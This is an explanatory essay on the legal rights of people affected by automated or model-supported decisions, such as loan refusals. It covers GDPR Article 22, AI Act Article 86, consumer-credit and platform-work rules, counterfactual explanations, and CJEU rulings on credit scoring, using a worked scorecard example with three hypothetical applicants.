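In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, PPC Land reports.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. The first bank could then more easily justify its automatic refusals, but the safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain. The Dutch government warned that some of the proposed GDPR changes go beyond simplification and threaten core data protection principles. The proposal was part of the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators passed the AI changes first and, according to White & Case, were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in the summer of 2026.

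### When human involvement is meaningful

The GDPR doesn't further define a solely automated decision, so regulators have set the test. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats their example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

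The AP has tried to turn this into guidance an office can use. Its consultation text of March 2025, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), draws on the EU guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its own staff's experience. The AP also discussed the text with other European authorities. In its announcement, *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the AP stressed that the intervention must not be merely symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result.

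The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes four pillars and a requirement that assessors consider all relevant factors, beyond those the algorithm used. The pillars are the people who assess cases, the technology and its design, the work process, and governance, which Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also lists. A loan officer who checks the model's arithmetic but looks only at the model's input adds very little. The promotion letter was relevant but not part of that input, so under the AP's approach the officer should have considered it.

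The nurse's loan officer only partly meets these tests. The officer knows about lending and can approve a loan above the cut-off, but didn't read the letter, couldn't easily question the phone bills and had forty files to clear. If the whole office worked this way, I expect most regulators would find the human involvement insufficient.

The answer is less clear when the office usually reviews files properly but the officer skips one. The 2018 guidelines describe a routine, which suggests looking at the general pattern. Article 22 refers to "a decision", which suggests looking at the nurse's file alone. The second reading fits the purpose of the right better, because the bank's good record with other applicants did not help the nurse. But it is much harder to apply, since a single confirmed refusal looks the same whether or not the officer thought about it.

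### An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act

The argument about the officer does not arise under Article 86, which covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system", according to the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's original proposal did not include this right. AlgoSoc recounts that the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to protect people sufficiently, and that the right entered the Act later in the legislative process.

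Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, argues that Article 86 covers both solely automated decisions and those a person takes with the help of a system's output. Her first argument is from the wording, which refers to the system's role in the procedure. She reads "on the basis of the output" as covering decisions with or without a person involved. AlgoSoc likewise thinks the system's role can range from advising on the decision to fully determining it. On this reading, the nurse would have the right to an explanation at all three banks above, provided the decision met the other conditions.

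Article 86 is less clear about how strongly the decision must depend on the output. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, summarises the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article doesn't use that word, and a bank could use it to argue that its officer relied mostly on other things. Systems that don't materially influence decisions can already escape the high-risk category, so a second, higher threshold seems unnecessary. A benefits case could still be difficult. If a fraud score leads an official to investigate a family and the official finds an undeclared salary, the authority will say it acted on the salary, not the score.

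The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, and must affect the person in a way "that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł takes this to mean that the affected person judges the harm. AlgoSoc sees the condition more as a filter that spares deployers from explaining systems with insignificant effects. The words "they consider" support Nizioł's reading on harm, but a court still has to assess whether the effect is significant.

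Several groups fall outside the right altogether:

- people affected by critical infrastructure systems, such as those for electricity supply, which are in point 2 of Annex III
- people affected by high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, unless the system is also listed in Annex III
- people affected by a system that the provider has exempted from the high-risk category
- people whose case comes under an exception or restriction in EU law, or in national law that complies with it

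The third exclusion is a particular problem because the provider makes the assessment. AlgoSoc worries that operators will claim these exemptions for systems that should be classified as high-risk, and that a person who asks for an explanation would then receive none.

Another gap arises when a credit agency runs the model. Article 86 concerns a decision "taken by the deployer", but the agency might be the deployer while the bank takes the decision. Unless the bank also counts as a deployer, the nurse might have no right against either of them.

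Under Article 86(3), the right also applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. BEUC concludes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent" allow a reading in which the GDPR covers the model's logic and Article 86 covers whatever the GDPR leaves out, such as the loan officer's part in the decision. For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive now provides a right to an explanation as well, so Article 86 may add little. It should matter more in hiring or public benefits. AlgoSoc points out that it can also help where no personal data is involved, such as when a system manages workers using other kinds of data.

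Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision, human intervention or a correction, and it sets no deadline for the answer. A bank could reply that it used a credit-scoring model, that the nurse's risk was above the limit, and that an officer reviewed the file and agreed. This arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the nurse would still know nothing about the phone bills.

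BEUC argues that such a reply would not be enough. The Court of Justice has reasoned that information given under the GDPR must be good enough for people to use their other rights, and BEUC concludes from this that a deployer must disclose the specific data it used and how they led to the outcome. A recital of the AI Act supports this by describing the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. BEUC also expects the explanation to help consumers identify failures in data quality, validation or human oversight. This goes further than the Act's text, since a bank can describe the main elements of one refusal without discussing how the provider tested the model. BEUC may have noticed the difficulty, because it asks for official guidelines and, if those fail, new legislation. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked and, if they refuse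 to explain, to give reasons within a short deadline.

### Complaints to an authority

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the affected person, so a consumer group or a former loan officer could complain. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and to handle them under its own procedures. It doesn't guarantee the complainant a ruling, and nothing in it allows the authority to grant the nurse a loan.

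BEUC recommends using the two articles in sequence, by asking for an explanation first and then complaining if the answer suggests a breach. This would give authorities better complaints, but only if the explanation reveals signs of a breach. A bank that has broken the oversight rules is unlikely to disclose that when explaining a single loan decision.

An affected person may also have no authority to write to. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), found in July 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified a single point of contact, and three more notifications were awaiting final national decisions.

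Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but a complaint under it requires an infringement of the Act. The bank has no duty under the Act to appoint a competent loan officer until December 2027, so the nurse can't yet complain that it failed to. She can already complain to the data protection authority about the wrong phone bills, and that complaint has better prospects. The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent and keep her informed, and it can order a correction. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 170* confirms that Article 85 doesn't affect such other remedies.

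### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Digital Omnibus postponed a rule that Article 86 depends on without postponing Article 86 itself. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where that article gives another date, and Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no date of its own, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns only the output of high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections.

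The right arguably exists already. The legislators listed the exceptions in detail, down to single paragraphs, and could easily have added Article 86. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by pointing to missing standards and authorities, but a bank hardly needs a technical standard to tell a nurse why it refused a loan. Article 86 also identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which is already public. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise ties the later dates to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3.

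The opposing argument is that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 covers nothing for now. Relying on Annex III alone would also have the odd effect of making the right broader in 2026 than in 2028, because the exemption for systems without material influence is in Article 6(3), which is postponed too.

The transitional rule for older systems, Article 111(2), strengthens this side. The text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts operators of unchanged older systems from the whole regulation, and deployers are operators. Any scoring system that a bank uses today is older than December 2027. If the system is not yet high-risk, Article 86 doesn't help the nurse, and if it is high-risk, Article 111(2) seems to release the bank.

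For private deployers, the second position looks stronger, although no court or EU body appears to have ruled on the point. Neither Recital 40 of the Omnibus, which explains the new dates, nor FPF's account of them mentions Article 86. A cautious bank would answer requests now. If Article 111(2) limits Article 86, the effect will last well beyond 2027, because a bank could keep an unchanged scoring model for years without owing an explanation under the Act. Public authorities would have to comply by August 2030.

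### Laws that treat the reviewer differently

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then request an explanation, express a view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights don't depend on whether a loan officer was involved or how careful the officer was. This makes them much better for a refused borrower than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which someone must first establish how much the officer contributed.

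The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery couriers, takes a similar approach. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) describes its Article 11 as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. The right also covers decisions that an automated system only supports. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks, and only a human can decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

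The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the United Kingdom's rules on solely automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now take most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules still cover only solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so the scope of the rules could change without a new Act.

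California defines human involvement more precisely. Under its privacy agency's 2025 regulations, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. The nurse's loan officer would fail the second requirement. But if an officer meets all three, the rules on automated decisions don't cover the technology, and the applicant loses the rights to notice, to information and to opt out that those rules provide. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

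Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have suited the nurse best. It covered adverse decisions in which an AI system was a substantial factor, even if a person made the decision. It required the deployer to give the main reasons for the decision, let the consumer correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before these duties took effect, so the 2024 text illustrates a possible design but may not match current Colorado law.

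| Law | When the right arises | What the person can obtain | Does a meaningful reviewer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output | An explanation | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review | No |
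| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation and a human review | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision | Yes |
| California's 2025 regulations | Significant decision in which technology replaces human involvement | Notice, information, and an opt-out or in some cases a human appeal | Yes |
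| Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024 | Adverse decision in which AI is a substantial factor | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | No |

The laws with "Yes" in the last column give organisations a reason to appoint competent reviewers, but also to exaggerate what those reviewers do. The other laws avoid that problem but create difficulty at the appeal instead. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive entitles the nurse to a review but doesn't specify what information the reviewer must have. If the reviewer has only the loan officer's file and the current credit record, the bank can provide the full review without discovering why the model returned 18%.

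## Why a challenge needs the model's inputs and result

A model-supported decision depends on the model's input and output, the reviewer's other information, and the weight the reviewer gave to each. The model *f* turns the input *x* into the output *s* = *f*(*x*). The reviewer then combines *s* with other information *z* to reach the decision *d* = *R*(*s*, *z*), where *R* is the reviewer's way of weighing the two. The other customer's phone bills are part of *x*, and the promotion letter is part of *z*. If an officer always follows the score, *R* ignores *z*.

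The nurse knows only that *d* is "refuse". That could have resulted from a false entry in the input, a poor model, an unread attachment, a prejudiced officer or a sound assessment. To challenge the refusal, the nurse has to identify a fault and show that it may have changed the result. Both are hard to do without the model's input and output.

### Grounds for a challenge

How much a person must know depends on what the challenge is meant to achieve. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. Their definition requires only enough evidence to start a review, which means showing a serious possibility of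 error.

Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower who is refused a consumer loan can request a review without any evidence. A rejected job applicant often has no such right and may need to show a possible error before anyone will review the decision. Both still need evidence to win, and the evidence they need depends on the grounds for the challenge.

| Ground | From the input | From the output | What else the person needs |
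|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The entries the model received | The original score, and the score with correct data | Proof of the true facts |
| Unlawful or irrelevant data | Whether the factor was there | Whether the score changes when the factor changes | The law or argument against using it |
| Faulty output | The values, to recalculate or test the score | The score | The scoring rules, or results from comparable models |
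| A case the model does not fit | What the model had no data about | Whether the score led to the refusal | Evidence of the missing circumstances |
| Uncritical reliance | What only a person could have taken into account | The result that the reviewer followed | The rest of the file, the reviewer's reasons and the time spent |
| Unjustified departure from the model | Little, unless the reviewer doubted the data | That the model favoured the applicant | The reviewer's reasons |

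A faulty output is probably the hardest of these to prove. If the nurse would have repaid, the refusal was in one sense a mistake, but a well-calibrated model can still make many such mistakes.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two kinds of error. A decision is *normatively* incorrect if it misjudges what the person would do, and *epistemically* incorrect if the person's true features put the real probability of the outcome on the other side of the cut-off. An applicant can rarely prove either error directly, because a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay and nobody observes the real probability.

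The bank could test how much its decision depended on arbitrary choices made in building the model, such as the random seed. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank builds 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the nurse's loan application while 30 would approve it. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about the nurse, and if approval is correct, 70% are. Either way, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This calculation assumes that the input is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. A 30% chance of error seems enough to justify a review, but not enough by itself to reverse the decision.

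### Three applicants with the same letter

A scorecard simple enough to work out by hand shows what the input and output each contribute. An invented lender calculates:

score = 600 − 60 × missed payments + months at current address − 0.5 × percentage of available credit used

An applicant passes with a score of 580 or more. Applicants A, B and C have each lived at their address for 24 months and use 40% of their available credit. With no missed payments, an applicant with this record scores 600 + 24 − 20 = 604. One missed payment lowers the score to 544.

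| Applicant | Missed payments in the input | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, which is an error | 544 (604 with correct data) | The reviewer followed the score |
| B | 0 | 604 | The reviewer refused the loan anyway |
| C | 1, which is genuine | 544 | The reviewer followed the score, and neither the model nor the reviewer knew that C was in hospital when the payment was due |

The lender sends all three the same letter, saying that it has assessed the application and can't offer a loan.

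**If the lender discloses only the input**, A sees a record of a missed payment that never happened and can demand a correction. But A can't tell whether the error caused the refusal. If the pass mark were 610, A would have failed even with the correct score of 604. If a missed payment lowered the score by only 20 points, A would have scored 584 and passed despite the error, so the refusal would have come from the reviewer. The lender could correct the record and reply that its decision stands, and A would have no way to dispute that.

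B would see three accurate entries and might well blame the credit use. B could then spend a year paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with the refusal.

**If the lender discloses only the score and the pass mark**, A and C both learn that they got 544 and needed 580. They can't tell that A's record is false, or that C's is true but has a good excuse. B gains the most. B's score of 604 is a pass, so a person must have refused the application. B can stop looking for mistakes in the data and ask for the reviewer's reasons. The reviewer may have had a good reason, such as B losing a job after applying, or may have been prejudiced.

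B's situation gets little attention in theories that assume the machine decides. Huang and Grote make that assumption for simplicity. They explain that human discretion complicates matters because a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, and they leave that problem for another paper. But an account of most decisions covered by the AI Act's oversight rules has to include human discretion.

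With both the input and the output, A knows about the false entry and the 36-point shortfall, but doesn't know that a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points. A also needs the score that the model returns with the entry corrected, which is 604. So the input and the original score are necessary for A's challenge but not quite sufficient. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If A can prove the true facts and the model then returns a pass, the lender can't easily defend the refusal without doubting the model it relies on.

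C's entries and score are correct, and rerunning the model will always return 544. C can learn from the input that the model counts missed payments but has no entry for the reason. Freiesleben and colleagues call C's hospital record neglected overruling evidence, meaning a fact outside the input that would change the decision if someone considered it. Their example is the drafts and version history produced by a student accused of cheating. C's complaint is that nobody considered the hospital record, though it may not be enough to change the decision, since an illness that still prevents C from working could make default more likely.

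### What the appeal reviewer needs

Suppose A and C both appeal. The lender's records for them show the same three entries and the same score. Even an appeal reviewer with a perfect log can't tell the two cases apart until A says "I never missed a payment" and C says "I was in hospital". Neither is likely to say so without learning that the input listed a missed payment. The lender therefore has to disclose the input to both the applicant and the appeal reviewer before the appeal.

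The person reviewing B's appeal also needs the model's original output. Without it, the reviewer would probably assume that the model had recommended refusal, and might defer to a recommendation the model never made. A reviewer who can see the score of 604 knows to ask the loan officer to explain the refusal.

The form of the appeal matters as well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe four ways in which an organisation might respond when someone contests an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR:

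- a person decides afresh without using the model
- a person decides, taking into account the model's assessment, the individual's objections or both
- a person checks the data and processing, and the model then decides again
- the model decides again with nobody involved

The third suits A, whose only problem is a false entry. It would not help C, whose data are accurate, because running the model again would give 544 again. C needs one of the first two. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a new decision by a person is no longer solely automated, so the individual loses the Article 22 safeguards against it. C might have to give up the right to contest to get a hearing.

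They also note that explaining the original decision would have no practical effect if a person started again and ignored the model. A challenge would not need the model's output in that case, since a fresh and independent assessment could put things right for A, B and C without anyone looking up a score. The input would still matter, because the assessment could go wrong for A if the new reviewer read the same false credit record and so had the same reason to refuse.

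### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people like A without explaining how the model works. Such an explanation names input values that would have led to a different decision if they had changed and the rest of the input had stayed the same. In their example, the bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. They want organisations to provide these explanations on request, even if a person took part in the decision.

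They see three uses for these explanations, which are understanding a decision, contesting it, and changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. For someone contesting a decision, the main advantage is knowing which data to check. The GDPR lets people correct wrong data, but organisations don't have to identify the entries that most influenced a decision, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items.

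For A, one sentence would be almost enough: "If the record had shown no missed payment, you would have scored 604 and passed." The argument for disclosing the input and output still applies, even though A could win without seeing either in full. The sentence contains the decisive part of both, and the lender has to choose it from many others that are equally true.

A needs 36 more points. The lender could also say that A would have passed by staying at the same address for another 36 months, or by paying off all the credit (20 points) and staying 16 months longer. Software usually searches for the smallest change, but somebody has to decide whether 36 months is a smaller change than one missed payment. The lender doesn't know that the missed payment is false, so it has no reason to mention it first, and if A hears only about the 36 months, A will wait three years.

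Huang and Grote argue that people should be free to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it doesn't involve the smallest change. They point out that contesting a decision requires different counterfactuals from improving one's chances. To improve, a person needs to know about things they can change, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about traits they can't change, such as race or age. Lenders and applicants also have opposing interests in a dispute, and a lender that selects the counterfactuals can leave out embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote call this practice "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from other philosophers.

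The method cannot explain B's refusal. The model passed B, so the software could only identify changes to the input that would have made B fail.

One solution is to let the affected person query the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars have confused explaining a decision with being able to challenge it. Its proposed "counterfactual interrogation rights" would let people change the input, see whether the result changes, and use this as evidence in an appeal. Huang and Grote suggest something similar with a limited number of queries. A would try "missed payments: 0" first, but would only think of that after seeing the original input, so the right to query the model works best together with disclosure.

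Counterfactuals are also weaker evidence of error than they seem. Suppose an applicant with 579 points learns that one more month at the same address would have brought approval. Any pass mark separates people who are nearly alike, so this doesn't show that the refusal was arbitrary. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if two such applicants should have received the same decision, it follows only that one of the two decisions was wrong, and the mistake might have been to approve the other applicant. A's counterfactual is much stronger because A can prove that the changed entry is the true one.

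#### Trade secrets and gaming

A lender may object that queries would expose its model, and with this scorecard they would. The formula has four unknown numbers (the starting score and three weights), so A's original score and three well-chosen queries would reveal all of it. Queries would reveal much less about a complex model, and the lender could return only "pass" or "refuse". Wachter and colleagues expect few problems if there is a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals.

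The trade secrecy objection is much weaker against disclosing the input and the original score, which describe A rather than the formula. Organisations have nevertheless claimed trade secrecy broadly. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a New York defence lawyer wrote that these claims regularly kept defendants from information they could have used to challenge computer-derived evidence in cross-examination. Courts have since had to decide how to balance trade secrecy against defendants' need for that information.

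Another worry is gaming, in which people who know what a model counts may change their data without changing what the data are meant to measure. An applicant who owes €4,000 on a card with a €10,000 limit uses 40% of the available credit. If the card company raises the limit to €20,000, the share falls to 20% and the score rises by 10 points, although the debt is the same. Paying bills on time also raises the score, but it isn't gaming because the lender wants applicants to do it.

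Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, answers that institutions should tell people what causes good outcomes, rather than which stand-ins the ranking uses. Universities that knew only the stand-ins might build sports facilities to climb a ranking without making students better off. This is a good answer for someone planning a future application, but it doesn't work for A, who has to know about the entry the model used.

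A better answer for A is that the decision is already in the past. Nobody can change last spring's credit use after learning that it lowered their score by 20 points. An applicant could lie to the appeal reviewer about a missed payment, but the reviewer can ask for a bank statement. Some risk remains, because people can apply again or share what they have learned. The risk is greater in fraud detection, where a list of warning signs would help people who are hiding something. In such cases, an authority might reasonably show a family the facts it holds about them but withhold how much each one counts.

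### Whether general rules would be enough

Legal and philosophical accounts of contestation disagree about how much a person needs to know about their own case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that authorities must follow fair procedures when making decisions about people. Proposals in the United States at the time mostly favoured checking whole systems through audits and impact assessments, and the paper argues for the individual right in addition to these checks.

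An audit of the scorecard can't replace A's complaint. An auditor might find that the lender attaches the wrong payment record to one applicant in 200 and consider this tolerable, but only A can say that A is one of those applicants. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors, so A's complaint might also help the next applicant with a common name.

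Kaminski and Urban sort rights to contest along two scales. The first runs from detailed rules fixed in advance, such as deadlines for complaints and replies, to general standards that someone interprets later. The second runs from rights that mainly guarantee a procedure to rights that also settle what the person is entitled to. On the first scale, the Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline for answering a request for review is a rule, while the GDPR's bare right "to contest the decision" looks more like a standard.

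A right to challenge with strict deadlines can still do nothing for C. The lender could hold a hearing within two weeks and refuse again, because no rule sets how much weight it must give a hospital stay. Kaminski and Urban recognise that meaningful challenges are impossible without proper notice and transparency. Even a generous procedure would not help A much if A did not know about the missed payment.

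Vredenburgh's central idea is informed self-advocacy, an affected person's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. She compares people who lack it to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him.

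She concludes that institutions must explain their rules and the reasons for them, but usually need not reconstruct how they reached each decision. Personalised explanations would be too expensive, and a general description of the rules, with free expert help, would often be enough. Her best example is an Australian system for detecting welfare debts, which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 would appear to have earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without details of their own cases.

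This is a serious objection, but the Australian recipients had information that A lacks. They knew the output, a debt, from the notice, and they knew their own earnings, so the published method was all they still needed. Publishing the method also worked because the system made the same mistake about everyone with irregular income. A could know the lender's whole formula and still not discover that someone had recorded a missed payment. Knowing the general rules helps most with finding faults in those rules, but the faults in A's and B's cases are specific to those cases.

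Vredenburgh's point about cost also has less force against disclosing records. Explaining a complex model to each applicant could be expensive, but the lender already had the input and score when it made the decision, so it only has to keep and send them. For the same reason, the argument for disclosure can hold even if one doubts that there is a general right to explanation. *No right to an explanation* (Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, 2025) argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research lab MINT. But A's request for three entries and two scores is well targeted and costs the lender little to meet.

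Vredenburgh is right that many people need more than records to challenge a decision. She discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who failed to get several low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people who learn that they scored "red" have no lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh wants free advisers to help them. An adviser who sees many refused applicants could also notice patterns that no single applicant could see.

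### Challenges that need something else

Some challenges succeed without the model's input or output. Bellovin's *Contestability* discusses *Ledgerwood*, a 2017 Arkansas case in which the challengers succeeded because a state agency had not given proper notice. They did not need to show that any particular score was wrong.

In *Case 2*, Zußner (2026) reaches a similar result under Austrian law in an invented case about a refused licence. The applicant, Ms Tramp, can have the refusal set aside because the authority did not give adequate reasons. She has no right to the source code unless it is in the case file, but she must be able to understand clearly which factors led to the refusal. Her challenge may only get her a better-reasoned refusal, but the new reasons may reveal the facts she needs for a challenge on the merits. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026)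 compares several legal systems and finds that they agree on keeping basic guarantees of good administration when authorities automate decisions. A private lender's customers can't always rely on the same guarantees.

Proving discrimination often requires data about other people, but one counterfactual is sometimes enough. If an employer's model would have selected an applicant for interview had the applicant been white, with nothing else changed, Huang and Grote think this can justify demanding a new decision, even if the model treats racial groups alike on average. But people may need many queries to find such a case. For example, a model might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. Three characteristics with two values each give seven alternative combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. A limit on queries that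 protects a lender's secrets therefore also makes this kind of discrimination harder to find.

The lender's scorecard doesn't contain race or nationality, so nobody could find discrimination by changing those entries. But it rewards people for staying at one address, which may put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. Suppose 30 of 100 recent immigrants pass, compared with 60 of 100 other applicants. One applicant's inputs and score wouldn't show this gap. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

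B has the same difficulty with the reviewer. Because of their own score of 604, B may suspect that the officer overrides passing scores mainly for people with foreign names, but B can't check this without the scores and decisions of other applicants.

Other people's privacy also becomes a real obstacle here. The lender can't simply give B a hundred credit files, but it could publish pass rates and override rates for groups large enough that nobody can be identified, or let a regulator or independent expert examine the files. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, which would suit a dispute about a pattern better than B's individual appeal.

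Privacy can be an issue in an ordinary data error too. The two phone bills in the nurse's input belonged to another customer, so the bank can't disclose the full input without revealing something about that person. Withholding the bills entirely would protect the other customer's privacy but leave the nurse responsible for that customer's debts. The bank could instead show the dates, the amounts and the phone company and leave out the name and account number, which would be enough for the nurse to say that the bills were not hers.

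**An unjustified rule** is also difficult to challenge, because a person can know exactly what caused a refusal without knowing whether it was justified. The scorecard adds a point for every month at an address. An applicant who moved recently can learn that this led to the refusal, but they need to know why the lender uses the rule to argue that it is unfair. Vredenburgh gives the example of employers who check credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who knows only that their credit score was too low is unlikely to realise that the employer was using it to judge trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor measure of that.

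*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation of how a decision came about from a justification, which gives people reasons to accept it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that contestability depends more on understanding why a decision is correct than on seeing how an algorithm works. That seems right for the rule about addresses, but for A, a justification would be a poor substitute for the records. Even if the lender had an excellent justification for deducting points from people who miss payments, it wouldn't apply to A, who hadn't missed one.

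In 2021, the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer presented Algocate, an interactive tool. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, the tool lets people contest a decision by referring to norms and generates evidence for and against it. C could then argue from a norm such as "do not penalise people for payments missed through illness", instead of looking for a mistake in the arithmetic. But the organisation must first write down all its norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments, so the lender would have to decide in advance how much a hospital stay counts against a missed payment. The lender is least likely to have a norm ready for cases like C's, because if it had such a rule, it could have put it in the scorecard.

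## What courts and regulators have required

The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to the nurse's bank until December 2027, so courts have not yet had to decide whether a loan officer could oversee a scoring model "effectively". Existing rulings apply data protection law or the older principle that authorities must give people a fair hearing. They address whether a person really made the decision and what the model received and returned, neither of which the nurse can tell from the letter.

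The most important rulings come from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), mostly as preliminary rulings. A national court that is unsure what EU law means pauses its case and sends questions to the CJEU. The CJEU interprets the law and the national court then decides the case, so a person can get a favourable interpretation from the CJEU and still face years of litigation in their own country.

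### A score can be the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

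That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judgment, reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen*, sets three conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (paragraph 43). The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation (46). It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (48).

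The CJEU was mainly concerned about a gap in protection (61 to 63). If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally would not have the information to explain it. OQ could be left without an explanation from either. Noguera writes that companies had previously assumed that having a person at the last step kept them outside Article 22, even when that person relied heavily on a score.

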